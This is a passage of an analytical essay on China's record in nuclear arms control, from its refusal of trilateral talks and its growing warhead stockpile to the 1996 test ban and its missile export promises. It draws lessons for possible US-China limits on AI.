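If the talks stay this modest, China's nuclear refusal has little bearing on them, since nobody will ask it to limit anything. Still, China did not take up Washington's 2019 invitation to a two-way dialogue, so even technical talks are not certain. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that the two countries might discuss red lines and restrictions on release once they have built some trust. Their approach postpones the question of whether China would then accept any.

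### Why AI limits may be harder to accept

Many of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons make China more likely to refuse an AI offer. In 2020 China turned down talks about weapons that added nothing to its economy and that inspectors already knew how to count. A cap on AI training would do more economic harm and require China to reveal more. On this reasoning, the nuclear episode misleads by making China look more willing than it would be. Dodge and Hochberg rely on several of the same differences when they argue against any AI treaty. Lian Jye Su of Omdia, a technology research firm, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, and called AI a "core sovereignty capability".

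This reply is convincing for a low cap on training compute but much less convincing for a narrow rule about dangerous releases. Such a rule would slow China's growth only a little, and outsiders could test a model's answers without learning what else its data centre was running. The rule would also address a danger that both governments acknowledge.

China's language in bargaining over AI has resembled its language on nuclear weapons. Before the September talks its state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many observers took as a list of conditions. CCTV said that the two countries should separate genuine security threats from commercial competition, and that Washington must first prove that any rules were "equally effective against its own companies", which should submit to outside audits. CAP thought Washington had mostly met the second condition, citing among other things an Illinois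 law that will require independent audits from January 2028. That is generous, since it is only one state's law and the federal system for reviewing models was still secret. Chinese diplomats had also been demanding that the leader go first on warheads since long before 2019. If Beijing keeps answering AI proposals this way, its nuclear record will help predict how it bargains, even though AI gives it different reasons to want a deal.

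## Whether China's small arsenal was the real reason

Chinese officials refused nuclear talks in 2019 and 2020, saying that China had far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. If that was the real reason, China should have become more willing to talk, and perhaps to accept limits, as its arsenal grew. China has since nearly doubled its stockpile, and Trump has again asked for talks, so the years from 2021 to 2026 are a reasonable test.

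### The arsenal and the diplomacy side by side

The Pentagon estimates China's arsenal in an annual report to Congress. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) traces those estimates since 2020 and gives a separate one from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington. The table combines the Pentagon's figures with SIPRI's for 2020, 2025 and 2026 and a 2023 estimate by FAS researchers, reported in Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very* (2026). The ratios use the SIPRI or FAS figure where there is one, and otherwise the Pentagon's.

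| | Pentagon report | SIPRI or FAS | US warheads for each Chinese one | China's nuclear diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | 320 | 12 | Refused trilateral talks |
| 2021 | forecast of 700 by 2027 | – | – | No arms control talks with Washington |
| 2022 | over 400 | – | about 9 | Signed a five-power statement against nuclear war |
| 2023 | over 500 | 410 | 9 | Met US officials on arms control |
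| 2024 | over 600 | – | about 6 | Suspended those talks |
| 2025 | low 600s | 600 | 6 | Refused trilateral talks |
| 2026 | – | 620 | 6 | Refused in February, joined a three-way risk dialogue in November |

The ratio of US to Chinese warheads halved over the period. Nearly all of that change came from Chinese production, since the US stockpile fell only from about 3,800 warheads to 3,700. The American lead shrank much less than the ratio did, from 3,480 warheads to 3,080.

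Kristensen and Korda work on both the SIPRI and the FAS estimates, so agreement between the two does not confirm either. The Pentagon's figure roughly tripled while SIPRI's less than doubled, which suggests that some of the Pentagon's increase came from correcting a 2020 estimate that was too low. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce a total above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. They assume China has already made these warheads for missiles it is still deploying. Without those warheads, the stockpile would be about 460, and the United States would have eight warheads for each Chinese one.

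The buildup has also slowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Chinese production had fallen from an estimated 100 additional warheads a year, and SIPRI's figures show an increase of only 20 during 2025. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Breaking Defense (2025). To reach 1,000 by January 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year. It probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium to do so, but American forecasts have often been too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the Pentagon's count for 2020.

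Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. Many of China's silos may be empty, and the United States and Russia have far more warheads. But a Chinese official who says that China's forces are too small to limit must now be talking about warheads.

### Talks that started and stopped

In January 2022 China joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration did not commit any of them to reductions or inspections. In the Newsweek analysis *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, Feng (2026) calls it the closest China had come to a multilateral agreement on strategic risks.

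American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 for their first arms control talks in nearly five years. The Americans hoped to "manage competition" and reduce nuclear risks, while the Chinese emphasised cooperation over competition, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. China suspended the talks in 2024 after the United States sold more weapons to Taiwan. A Chinese official said that Washington had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" needed to continue. China had refused trilateral talks on the grounds that its arsenal was small, but it gave a different reason this time, when its arsenal was larger than it had ever been.

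China still cooperated in some ways that year. In September 2024 it surprised American officials by notifying the United States, France and some other countries before it test-launched an intercontinental missile, although it did not tell nearby Japan or the Philippines.

Trump called for nuclear talks with Russia and China again in August 2025, and China declined. Three months later, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* notes that it repeated the argument about the much larger American and Russian arsenals. The white paper, as quoted in the Miami Herald, described disarmament as a gradual process leading to a "downward balance". An equal ceiling that forced the larger powers to cut would fit that description much better than a freeze. But in the text printed by China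 Daily, the government also said it was improving its missiles' ability to penetrate defences and the survivability of what it called a "lean and effective" nuclear force. It gave no number for how large that force would need to be.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. A few weeks after meeting Trump in August 2025, Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. Trump turned him down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China, as the Arms Control Association recounts.

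In 2020, the former State Department official Andrea Thompson saw no incentive for China to negotiate before the treaty lapsed. China still refused after it lapsed. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to expect China to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*. Fu Cong had used the same phrase, at least in English translation, in February 2020, when China had about half as many warheads.

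US State Department officials said they had nonetheless held private, mid-level discussions with China about its nuclear forces and about American allegations that it had tested a weapon. The talks took place alongside meetings of the five nuclear powers, the latest of which was in New York in the week of 5 October. CNN reported that China had proposed that each country visit the other's nuclear weapons laboratories. Such visits would have been a sharp break with Chinese secrecy, but senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

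The contacts did not immediately change China's public position. After Xi visited Washington on 24 September, the White House said that Trump had "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations". The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) points out that the Chinese account of the meeting left this out. On 20 October, The Irish Times' *Trump wants to talk nuclear disarmament with China and Russia* (2026) reported that Beijing still did not want such talks.

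### What the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Xi, Putin and Trump met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said their countries would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

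The declaration set no date for the dialogue and included no steps to limit anyone's arsenal. Preventing proliferation mostly means stopping other countries from getting the bomb, so neither subject requires the three to discuss how many warheads China has. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and was not binding, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said that coordination would continue at working level.

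Two further pieces of evidence suggest that Xi may have moved further than the declaration shows. First, his own statement for the meeting left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts, although it called for nuclear weapons to be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". The omission could be significant, or it could be a host's courtesy. Xi didn't withdraw the demand, which his government had put in writing a year earlier.

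The second is Trump's story that China had offered to stop building if he cut 2,000 American warheads. His comments after the summit make it a little more credible that somebody had discussed such a number. He told Reuters that Xi agreed with him on the concept of limits, but that it was very hard for a country to say, "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half," which would be 2,000. This is still only Trump's version, and the next day he again complained that China was building at a "hot and heavy" pace, according to Associated Press' *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says a day after* (2026).

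If China did propose the exchange, it had moved much closer to ordinary bargaining, because it was offering something in return for American cuts instead of demanding them before it would negotiate.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the summit's result "useful but woefully insufficient" and the promised dialogue "nothing new", because the five nuclear powers already had a forum. He also pointed out that the 2022 statement had gone further. In it, the five expressed a desire to make progress on disarmament and named a world without nuclear weapons as the goal, and the presidents did neither in Shenzhen.

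Kimball is right about the content, but the format was new. China had spent seven years refusing to hold talks with only the United States and Russia, and Fu had objected even to the phrase "three largest" nuclear powers. In Shenzhen, Xi accepted a nuclear dialogue among the three countries, without Britain or France, while keeping China free to build up its arsenal.

### How much the gap explains

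The record up to February 2026 counts against a simple version of China's explanation. The ratio fell from twelve to one to six to one, but the Foreign Ministry repeated its answer word for word. The timing of the diplomatic changes also fits the explanation poorly. China's stockpile grew fastest between 2020 and 2024, yet the one official dialogue to come out of those years collapsed. The move towards a three-way dialogue came in 2026, after a year in which China added only about 20 warheads.

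A defender of China's explanation can reply that six to one is still a large gap and that China never promised to become gradually more flexible as it shrank. Fu said that China would join talks at parity, and other officials asked only for "drastic" American cuts. If China has a threshold, anywhere from parity to perhaps three to one, the ratio has not reached it. Even if China had 1,000 warheads, the United States would have 3.7 for each Chinese warhead. A shrinking gap apparently does not gradually soften China's position, but the period provides little evidence of how China would behave near parity.

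China cited the gap between its arsenal and those of the United States and Russia when it turned down trilateral negotiations on reductions, but it cited Taiwan when it broke off bilateral talks with the United States that included risk reduction. Having far fewer warheads is a sensible reason to object to numerical limits, but not to a hotline or launch notices, which don't require giving up any warheads. China's small arsenal was therefore probably a real reason for rejecting limits, but a poor explanation for its reluctance to discuss anything else.

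Even as a reason for rejecting limits, the small size of China's arsenal is hard to separate from a plan to build more. "Beijing wants more nukes, not fewer," Sean King, of the consultancy Park Strategies, told Feng. China's government would have refused in 2020 whether it thought its arsenal was unfairly small or had already decided to enlarge it, and both may have been true. It still cites the small size of its arsenal but will not discuss the arsenal's growth. It has called the Pentagon's figures exaggerated and has barely acknowledged the three silo fields that satellites photographed in the desert.

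The reported offer of November 2026 would help to show whether China mainly cared about the gap with the United States or wanted a larger arsenal for its own sake. If the United States cut 2,000 warheads from its stockpile and China stopped at 620, the ratio would fall to 2.7 to one. That would bring China closer to equality than building to 1,000 while the American stockpile stayed the same. If China mainly cared about the gap, it should want this trade. If it wanted a larger arsenal for its own sake, it would raise the idea only if it expected Trump to say no.

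The lesson for AI is that China may not become steadily more willing to accept limits as the gap narrows. If it wants to catch up before accepting any, it could cut the American lead from eight months to four and still refuse.

### Secrecy and Wu Riqiang's argument

Chinese officials also said in 2020 that a small force had to hide its size to survive. This explanation leads to a different test, which is whether enough Chinese warheads could survive an American attack and get past American defences, whatever the ratio between the two stockpiles.

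Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, bases his case for a change in Chinese policy on this idea. He divides arms control into limits on capabilities, which he says most people consider unrealistic while China is so far behind, and measures such as transparency and launch notifications. American officials wonder why China avoids the second kind when the Soviet Union accepted such steps. Wu answers that the Americans and Soviets each feared the other might strike first out of fear, so both gained from reassurance. China, as the weaker side, worried about being disarmed or coerced, and it put building a force that could retaliate ahead of reassurance.

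On this view, China's strategists are unlikely to see risk reduction as a shared interest until they believe their weapons can survive a first strike. A larger and better-protected force should therefore make China more willing to consider arms control, beginning with risk reduction. Robert Rust, who analyses China for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reads Wu as saying that the buildup "will force" China to adopt a new approach. Wu is more cautious in his Lawfare article, where he writes that Beijing "needs to" change its beliefs and that its willingness to do so depends partly on what the United States does.

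China's force has become harder to destroy. In addition to the silos, China has six submarines that reportedly patrol continuously, and bombers that may carry nuclear missiles. The Pentagon believes China's satellites can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes, perhaps early enough for China to fire back before the missile lands. A country that can do this depends less on hiding its weapons. It also has more to fear from a false alarm, so it has its own reason to want hotlines and launch notices.

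In the earlier example of an American first strike, if a tenth of China's warheads survived and 44 American interceptors, fired four at a time, stopped 11 of them, a buildup from 320 warheads to 620 would raise the number getting through from 21 to 51. But if the United States had 250 interceptors, it could stop all 62 survivors from the larger arsenal. The assumptions are invented, but the example shows why Wu asks Washington to restrain its defences as well as its offensive weapons. He says that China's nuclear establishment still worries about survival because of American plans such as "Golden Dome", Trump's proposed missile shield. If those plans succeed, China might feel no safer even with many more warheads.

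Wu's argument fits the order of events reasonably well. The notice before the 2024 missile test and the Shenzhen dialogue both concern risk, where he expected movement first. Some Chinese scholars also became more open to talks. In an August article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jiang (2026) proposed a nuclear summit, along with bilateral dialogues among the three countries to improve transparency.

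But the change in official behaviour is slight. China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017, and it still keeps its number of warheads secret. In September 2025, when China already had about 600 warheads, Wu's article described its reluctance to discuss risk reduction as "persistent". Leaders may take some years to absorb that they are safer. Wu calls this nuclear learning and thinks unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts contribute to it. In 2019, the year Trump first called for trilateral talks, the Pentagon stopped funding one important type of these meetings, which officials also attend.

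If Wu is right, the buildup that American policymakers want to stop may be what eventually makes China willing to talk. But Wu's argument is mainly about risk reduction, so it doesn't imply that China would then accept a ceiling. If China felt secure with 1,000 warheads, it might welcome a hotline and see even less need to limit its arsenal.

### Taiwan and bargaining between leaders

The state of US-China relations explains the starts and stops in talks better than the number of warheads does. China ended the bilateral talks because of Taiwan, and it agreed to the Shenzhen dialogue after Trump and Xi had visited each other's capitals that year. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers a more stable and respectful relationship a precondition for progress on arms control. This is consistent with China's long-standing refusal to treat nuclear weapons separately from other disputes.

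But good relations alone were not enough to bring China into talks. In February 2026, when a Trump visit to Beijing was already expected, China refused trilateral talks, and in September it did not mention Trump's proposal. Tong Zhao, the Carnegie analyst, suggested in March that foreign pressure on China to join had weakened because of American aggression towards Venezuela, Iran and Greenland. He thought some countries might even welcome China's military growth as a counterweight. If so, it became easier for China to refuse just as its relations with Washington were improving.

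Feng sees a more calculating motive, arguing that Beijing offers talks, and threatens to withdraw them, to win concessions. Trump badly wanted a nuclear agreement, so China could demand concessions in return for attending. Feng's main evidence is a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that Congress cleared in January 2026 and Trump had still not approved in November. He also notes that Xi had gained simply by hosting the summit, which presented China to the world as an equal superpower.

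Marshall Billingslea offered China this kind of status in 2020, and Fu dismissed it. But his offer came with public scolding, inspections and a demand to reverse the buildup. Xi received the status in Shenzhen without any of these. China may have always valued the status and objected to what Washington demanded in return.

Feng also expected Xi to suggest that Trump and Putin reduce their stockpiles first, knowing that they would probably refuse. Trump's story about the 2,000 warheads could easily describe such a suggestion. But Feng's theory can explain almost anything China does, since agreeing to talks would count as trading them for concessions and refusing would count as holding out for more. The delay in the Taiwan package is also weak evidence, since Trump had other reasons to want good relations with Xi.

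The Taiwan package could still help show which explanation is right. If Trump approves it and China then abandons the Shenzhen dialogue, as it did the bilateral talks in 2024, politics will again have mattered more than the balance of forces. If China keeps talking despite the sale, that would be the best evidence so far for Wu's view that a stronger China has its own reasons to reduce nuclear risks.

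## What China has signed, refused and proposed since 1963

China belongs to more than a dozen arms control regimes, but a country gives up little by joining a regime whose rules mainly bind others. A harder test of McGuire's view is whether China has ever accepted a limit that hurt it while it was behind. The one good example since 1963 is the nuclear test ban, which China signed in 1996. In the other cases, China refused, gave up little, or was not clearly behind.

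| Measure | Who designed it | China's position | What China would give up | How others could check | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | US, Soviet Union and Britain, then open to all | No bomb yet | Its first test, a year later | Their own intelligence | Denounced it |
| Strategic arms talks, 1980s | US and Soviet Union, for themselves | A few hundred warheads against tens of thousands | Freedom to build more | Inspections | Stayed out until the superpowers had cut deeply |
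| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Mainly the superpowers, then multilateral | A few hundred warheads against more than 10,000 each (1992) | Helping others to get the bomb | No compulsory inspection of its arsenal | Joined in 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Multilateral, with China | Not clearly behind | All chemical weapons | Inspections, including of industry | Ratified in 1997 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Multilateral, with China | 45 tests against more than 1,000 | All further tests | Monitoring stations, with inspections once in force | Signed in 1996, not ratified |
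| Missile export pledges, from 1988 | US, bilateral | The weaker power, but its own forces were not at issue | Some sales, mainly to Iran | US intelligence | Made several, kept some |
| Fissile material treaty | Multilateral, never negotiated | Much smaller stocks than the US or Russia | New bomb material | Not agreed | Supports it in principle |

### Early refusals and cheap memberships

China refused to sign the partial test ban in 1963, a year before its first nuclear test, which was above ground and would have been forbidden by the treaty. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Chinese government called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to protect the nuclear monopoly of the three countries that wrote it. Holding back China's programme was one of the treaty's aims. Almost any government in China's place would have refused, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether China dislikes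 arms control in general.

China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years, calling it a conspiracy in 1978, before joining in 1992. Joining did not limit its arsenal, because the treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states and forbids only other countries to acquire the bomb.

China's behaviour at the treaty's 1995 review conference is more informative. Members had to decide whether to extend the treaty for 25 years or indefinitely. In the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha, who led China's disarmament diplomacy at the time, says that Beijing switched to supporting 25 years just before the conference, without telling him, and that he persuaded it to switch back. His main argument was that many sponsors of an indefinite extension were poor countries friendly to China, and that opposing them would be politically wrong. He also pointed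 out that the sponsors already had a majority, so the extension would pass anyway. Sha's account favours himself, and nobody else involved has confirmed the details. But he knew his superiors, and his choice of main argument suggests that they cared about China's standing with developing countries.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required more of China. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, a 2000 article by Gill and Medeiros, counts it as one of only two multilateral agreements in which China had capped its own weapons under verifiable conditions. China's record under the convention shows that it can tolerate foreign inspectors, even in civilian industry. But the convention sets the same limit of zero for every member, and the United States and Russia had the largest stocks to destroy, so China did not have to accept an inferior position.

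### A condition that kept changing

In the early 1980s China said it would join nuclear reductions if the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" cuts instead. In 1995 it wanted reductions far beyond those under discussion, an end to shorter-range nuclear weapons and missile defences, and a joint promise of no first use. In the 2000s it said only that it would join when conditions were ripe.

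The two larger powers have since cut their stockpiles by much more than half, the one clear threshold in China's 1982 offer. But China withdrew that threshold before they reached it, and then added conditions on other subjects. The cuts therefore did not bring China into talks, which weakens the view that its objection was to the terms.

China can fairly reply that halving was never the whole condition, and that a superpower that cut its arsenal from 20,000 warheads to 10,000 would still have had dozens for each Chinese one. But Britain and France also had small arsenals, and neither made its own reductions depend on superpower cuts, though both, unlike China, could count on the United States as an ally. This history is a reason to be cautious about Trump's report that China would stop building if he cut 2,000 warheads. A number is more useful than "drastic" because both sides can tell when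 they have reached it, but only if China puts it in writing and doesn't change it later.

### What the test ban cost China

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. In June 1993, half a year before negotiations began, six Americans visited Beijing to discuss such a ban with about 25 Chinese nuclear experts. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993) is the American group's record of the meeting.

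The Chinese experts raised almost the same objections that Chinese officials would make to trilateral talks in 2020. The United States had carried out about 1,000 tests and China 38, so the experts argued that the Americans and Russians should stop first, without demanding that others stop too. They feared that a ban would freeze American and Russian superiority. They thought a promise of no first use mattered more than testing, and said that China might stop testing by September 1996 if all the nuclear powers made that promise. They also wanted a few more tests to finish work on explosives less likely to go off by accident, and were unsure whether they could finish by that date.

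The other powers did not all make the promise, but China signed the test ban treaty on 24 September 1996. It had carried out 45 tests, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000. That ratio of at least 22 to one is nearly twice the ratio of American to Chinese warheads in 2020. A test ban works like a freeze because each country stops testing but keeps what it has already learned. Weapons designers use data from old tests to check their computer models. One of the American visitors told his hosts that simulation and old data could keep existing warheads reliable, though specialists disagreed about how far the same methods would work for new designs. China therefore accepted a ban that left it with much less testing experience than the United States.

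China also abandoned several positions during the negotiations. The one it defended longest was an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers might use for mining or large earthworks. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), covers this dispute in detail. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried such explosions and given them up. Sha argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a promising technology. Others answered that a nuclear device for moving rock is also a bomb, and that laboratories would use the exception to keep designing weapons.

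China suggested letting only the recognised nuclear-weapon states carry out peaceful explosions, under international supervision. India, China's rival, then proposed adding any country that had already conducted one, as India said it had in 1974. Even Pakistan, a close friend of China, opposed the exception.

China retreated in stages on peaceful explosions. After failing to win support for an Iranian plan under which four-fifths of the treaty's members could approve an explosion, it offered to accept a general ban if a separate article allowed exceptions by consensus. On 6 June 1996 Sha said China could accept a temporary ban. Canada then worked out a compromise with China, under which a member may ask a review conference to consider peaceful explosions. That conference must agree by consensus, as must a second conference called to amend the treaty, so any single country can keep the ban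 in place indefinitely.

Many diplomats had assumed that China was defending peaceful nuclear explosions only to trade them away, in which case giving them up was no great sacrifice. UNIDIR reports that they began to doubt this as China staked more and more prestige on the issue. China's instructions to its negotiators remain secret, so its intentions are still uncertain.

China's concession on verification is more impressive. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, Sha was disappointed that the finished treaty contained no promise of no first use, and that it let a country use its own intelligence, as well as the treaty's monitoring network, to justify asking for an inspection. China had opposed this use of national intelligence throughout, and the experts in Beijing had wanted to outlaw monitoring techniques that were not available to everyone. The United States had by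 far the best satellites and sensors, so the final rule lets it use an advantage that China lacks to request inspections inside China.

China also won on the conditions for the test-ban treaty to enter into force. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford report by the Chinese specialist Zou Yunhua, explains that China insisted that every state able to test, including India and Pakistan, had to join first. The final text names 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* blames China's stubbornness more than India's for the treaty still not being in force. It points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any countries.

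### Why China signed

Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008) treats China's signing of the test ban as a puzzle because it did nothing for the country's relative power. He attributes the decision to social influence, meaning that governments care about approval and disapproval from a group they belong to, even when no material reward depends on it. Chinese diplomats had spent more than a decade at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and they wanted China to look like a responsible great power. The burden of signing fell mainly on the army and the weapons laboratories.

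Much of the disapproval of China's nuclear testing came from countries that China could not dismiss as Western. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. On 15 May 1995, days after promising "utmost restraint" at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, China exploded a bomb of around 100 kilotons. France resumed testing that September but finished in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing. Gill and Medeiros describe protests at Chinese embassies in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, all countries near the test site, and complaints from their governments about the environment. China's president, Jiang Zemin, said he understood the concern but there was no evidence of harm.

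The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), issued on the day of China's last announced test, supports this explanation. It describes the halt partly as a response to appeals from "the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon States". Governments like to present concessions as generosity, but China could have named other audiences instead of the one Sha had used to win the argument in 1995.

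Social pressure does not always work on China. Johnston discusses its refusal to sign the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. In his account, pressure failed in this case because campaigning groups had promoted the ban loudly, outside the usual negotiations between governments, and Beijing cared less about their disapproval than about that of other states. Ambrosetti (2010), in *Social States*, a French review of his book of the same title, finds this explanation illuminating.

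Ambrosetti is less persuaded that concern for reputation can be separated from material interest. A good reputation helps officials to obtain resources, and powerful governments can help to organise disapproval. Japan could use its aid to do so. It suspended grants to China after the May 1995 test and considered cutting off loans after the July 1996 test, but decided against it. Once China had signed the treaty, the two countries negotiated about $5.3 billion in new loans. Some analysts believed that China had cancelled a test in the autumn of 1995 to protect its aid. But Japan never cut off the loans that mattered most, so it seems unlikely that money alone changed China's nuclear policy.

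A less flattering explanation of China's restraint is that it had nearly finished testing. It conducted seven tests between the Beijing meeting and its moratorium, a considerably faster rate than before. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996), which China issued on 8 June, announced one more test before September, to make sure that its weapons were safe, and promised a halt afterwards. When the halt came, the government said that China now had a "capable and effective nuclear self-defence force". The Japan Times commentary *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) assumed that China had signed because it expected a technical breakthrough that would allow it to suspend testing, and doubted that it would really give up its test programme.

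Zou also points to ordinary national interests. China wanted a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy, and the treaty would bind other countries able to test. At the 1993 meeting, one of the Americans had pointed out that a ban could hold back India's nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros emphasise international pressure, but they also think China saw possible long-term gains for its security.

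These explanations are compatible. After its last tests, China could accept a test ban, but that does not explain why it signed one. It could have stopped testing without signing and kept the right to resume, which would have protected its weapons programme better and pleased its scientists more. Pressure from other countries explains the signing more convincingly, particularly since the army and the laboratories had deep reservations.

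The test ban is therefore strong evidence against the claim that China never accepts a limit that disadvantages it while it is behind. China signed the ban despite having described it as a way of freezing American superiority, and despite rules that would eventually open Chinese territory to inspection. But the powers that were ahead had stopped testing first, China had helped to write the treaty, and most of the developing world wanted it. None of this was true of the trilateral proposal in 2020. The ban also doesn't limit the number of weapons, and China has built hundreds of warheads since signing it.

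China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it. The United States also signed that year, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999. An opinion writer in China Daily (2014) blamed China's delay on American behaviour and was certain that China would ratify if the United States did. That is plausible, but China could ratify first. By waiting, it has again made its commitment depend on what the stronger power does.

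### Fissile material and the next limit

Sha says that the five nuclear powers planned to go straight from the test ban to a treaty ending the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs. The test ban would make it harder to improve weapons, and the fissile material treaty would make it harder to build more. China supports such a treaty in principle, but 30 years later nobody has negotiated it.

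Pakistan has repeatedly blocked negotiations on a fissile material treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, because it wants to catch up with India. China is therefore not mainly to blame for the deadlock. But the United States, Russia, Britain and France have all announced that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and China has not.

A ban on producing fissile material could disadvantage China more than the test ban did. The United States and Russia have far larger stocks, and the usual proposal would let them keep those stocks, so the treaty would come close to freezing the size of arsenals. In 1996 China accepted a freeze on testing after completing a final series of tests. If it follows the same pattern, it may accept a production ban only when it has enough fissile material for the arsenal it wants.

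There may soon be a chance to find out. In April 2026 France, which chairs the forum of the five nuclear powers, said the five would be urged to discuss a moratorium on production and bringing the test ban into force. According to the Arms Control Association, none of the five governments has disclosed the outcome of their October meeting.

### What China proposes instead

China has offered plenty of arms control of its own. In June 1996 it called on the other nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty in which they would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. It also wanted them to promise never to use or threaten to use such weapons against countries that have none. The government's statement of 29 July repeated both ideas, and went on to ask for four more things:

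- The largest nuclear powers should abandon their policy of nuclear deterrence and keep cutting their stockpiles drastically.
- Countries with nuclear weapons deployed abroad should bring them home.
- Nobody should develop or deploy space weapons or missile defences that upset strategic stability.
- All countries should negotiate a convention that bans and destroys nuclear weapons completely.

China had already made both promises about the use of its weapons, said that it kept none abroad, and had a far smaller stockpile to cut. The proposals would have forced the United States to change its strategy, its alliances and its missile defence plans, but would have required little change from China until the final convention. Such one-sidedness is normal in Wu Riqiang's account of arms control, and the American invitation of 2020 was just as one-sided from China's point of view.

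China's no-first-use proposals may still be sincere. If China and the United States each believed the other's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, China would have less reason to fear a disarming strike, and the United States would have less reason to fear that China might launch early out of fear of one. But neither could easily check the other's promise, and American allies might worry that Washington had weakened its commitment to protect them. China has repeated the idea for decades, perhaps partly because it can count on the United States to refuse.

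China also prefers to discuss nuclear weapons among all five recognised nuclear powers. They held such discussions during the test ban talks, when, according to Sha, the five met practically every day and rotated the chair weekly. Britain and France also have small arsenals, so China is less exposed in this group than in a meeting with only the United States and Russia. Hiim and Trøan argue that American pressure to join bilateral or trilateral talks may backfire, because Chinese leaders would find it politically difficult to give in, but that broader initiatives are harder to ignore because Chinese strategists worry about isolation. The test ban fits that argument well, although the five-power forum has yet to agree on any limit.

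### Promises about missile exports

A government's willingness to sign matters less if it does not comply. China's longest-running compliance dispute with the United States is over sales of missiles and nuclear technology, especially to Iran. The promises in dispute were bilateral and limited China's exports, not its own arsenal.

In October 1987 the Reagan administration stopped easing controls on technology sales to China because Iran was receiving Chinese Silkworm anti-ship missiles. China did not admit to the sales, although American satellites had photographed the missiles at Chinese ports. By March 1988 China had privately promised to stop the missile sales in return for an end to the American restrictions.

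China made a broader promise in 1991 and 1992, again in return for the lifting of sanctions. It agreed to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier countries that restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Gill and Medeiros think American pressure may have prevented the sale of complete M-9 and M-11 missiles to Iran. But Chinese companies kept helping Iran develop its own missiles. China argued that much of this help concerned a missile with a range of 180 kilometres, which the guidelines allowed. It also had not accepted the regime's annex of controlled components and technologies. Some of the equipment reportedly went into the Shahab-3, which has a much longer range.

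It can be hard to tell whether China has complied with an arms agreement. In September 1997, China's foreign minister reportedly gave Secretary of State Madeleine Albright a private, verbal promise to stop selling Iran two newer types of anti-ship missile. The CIA reported the following year that China had apparently stopped. In 1999, however, leaked American intelligence suggested that China had agreed to help Iran upgrade a different missile. China had kept its promise if it covered only the two named types, but may have broken it if it covered all anti-ship missiles. Outsiders could not tell which, because nobody had published the terms.

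American pressure worked best on nuclear exports to Iran. The United States could offer to activate a dormant 1985 agreement that would give China access to American civilian nuclear technology. President Clinton first had to certify that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons, and China made a series of concessions before his 1997 summit with Jiang. Gill and Medeiros conclude that the bargain limited, and perhaps ended, Chinese nuclear transfers to Iran.

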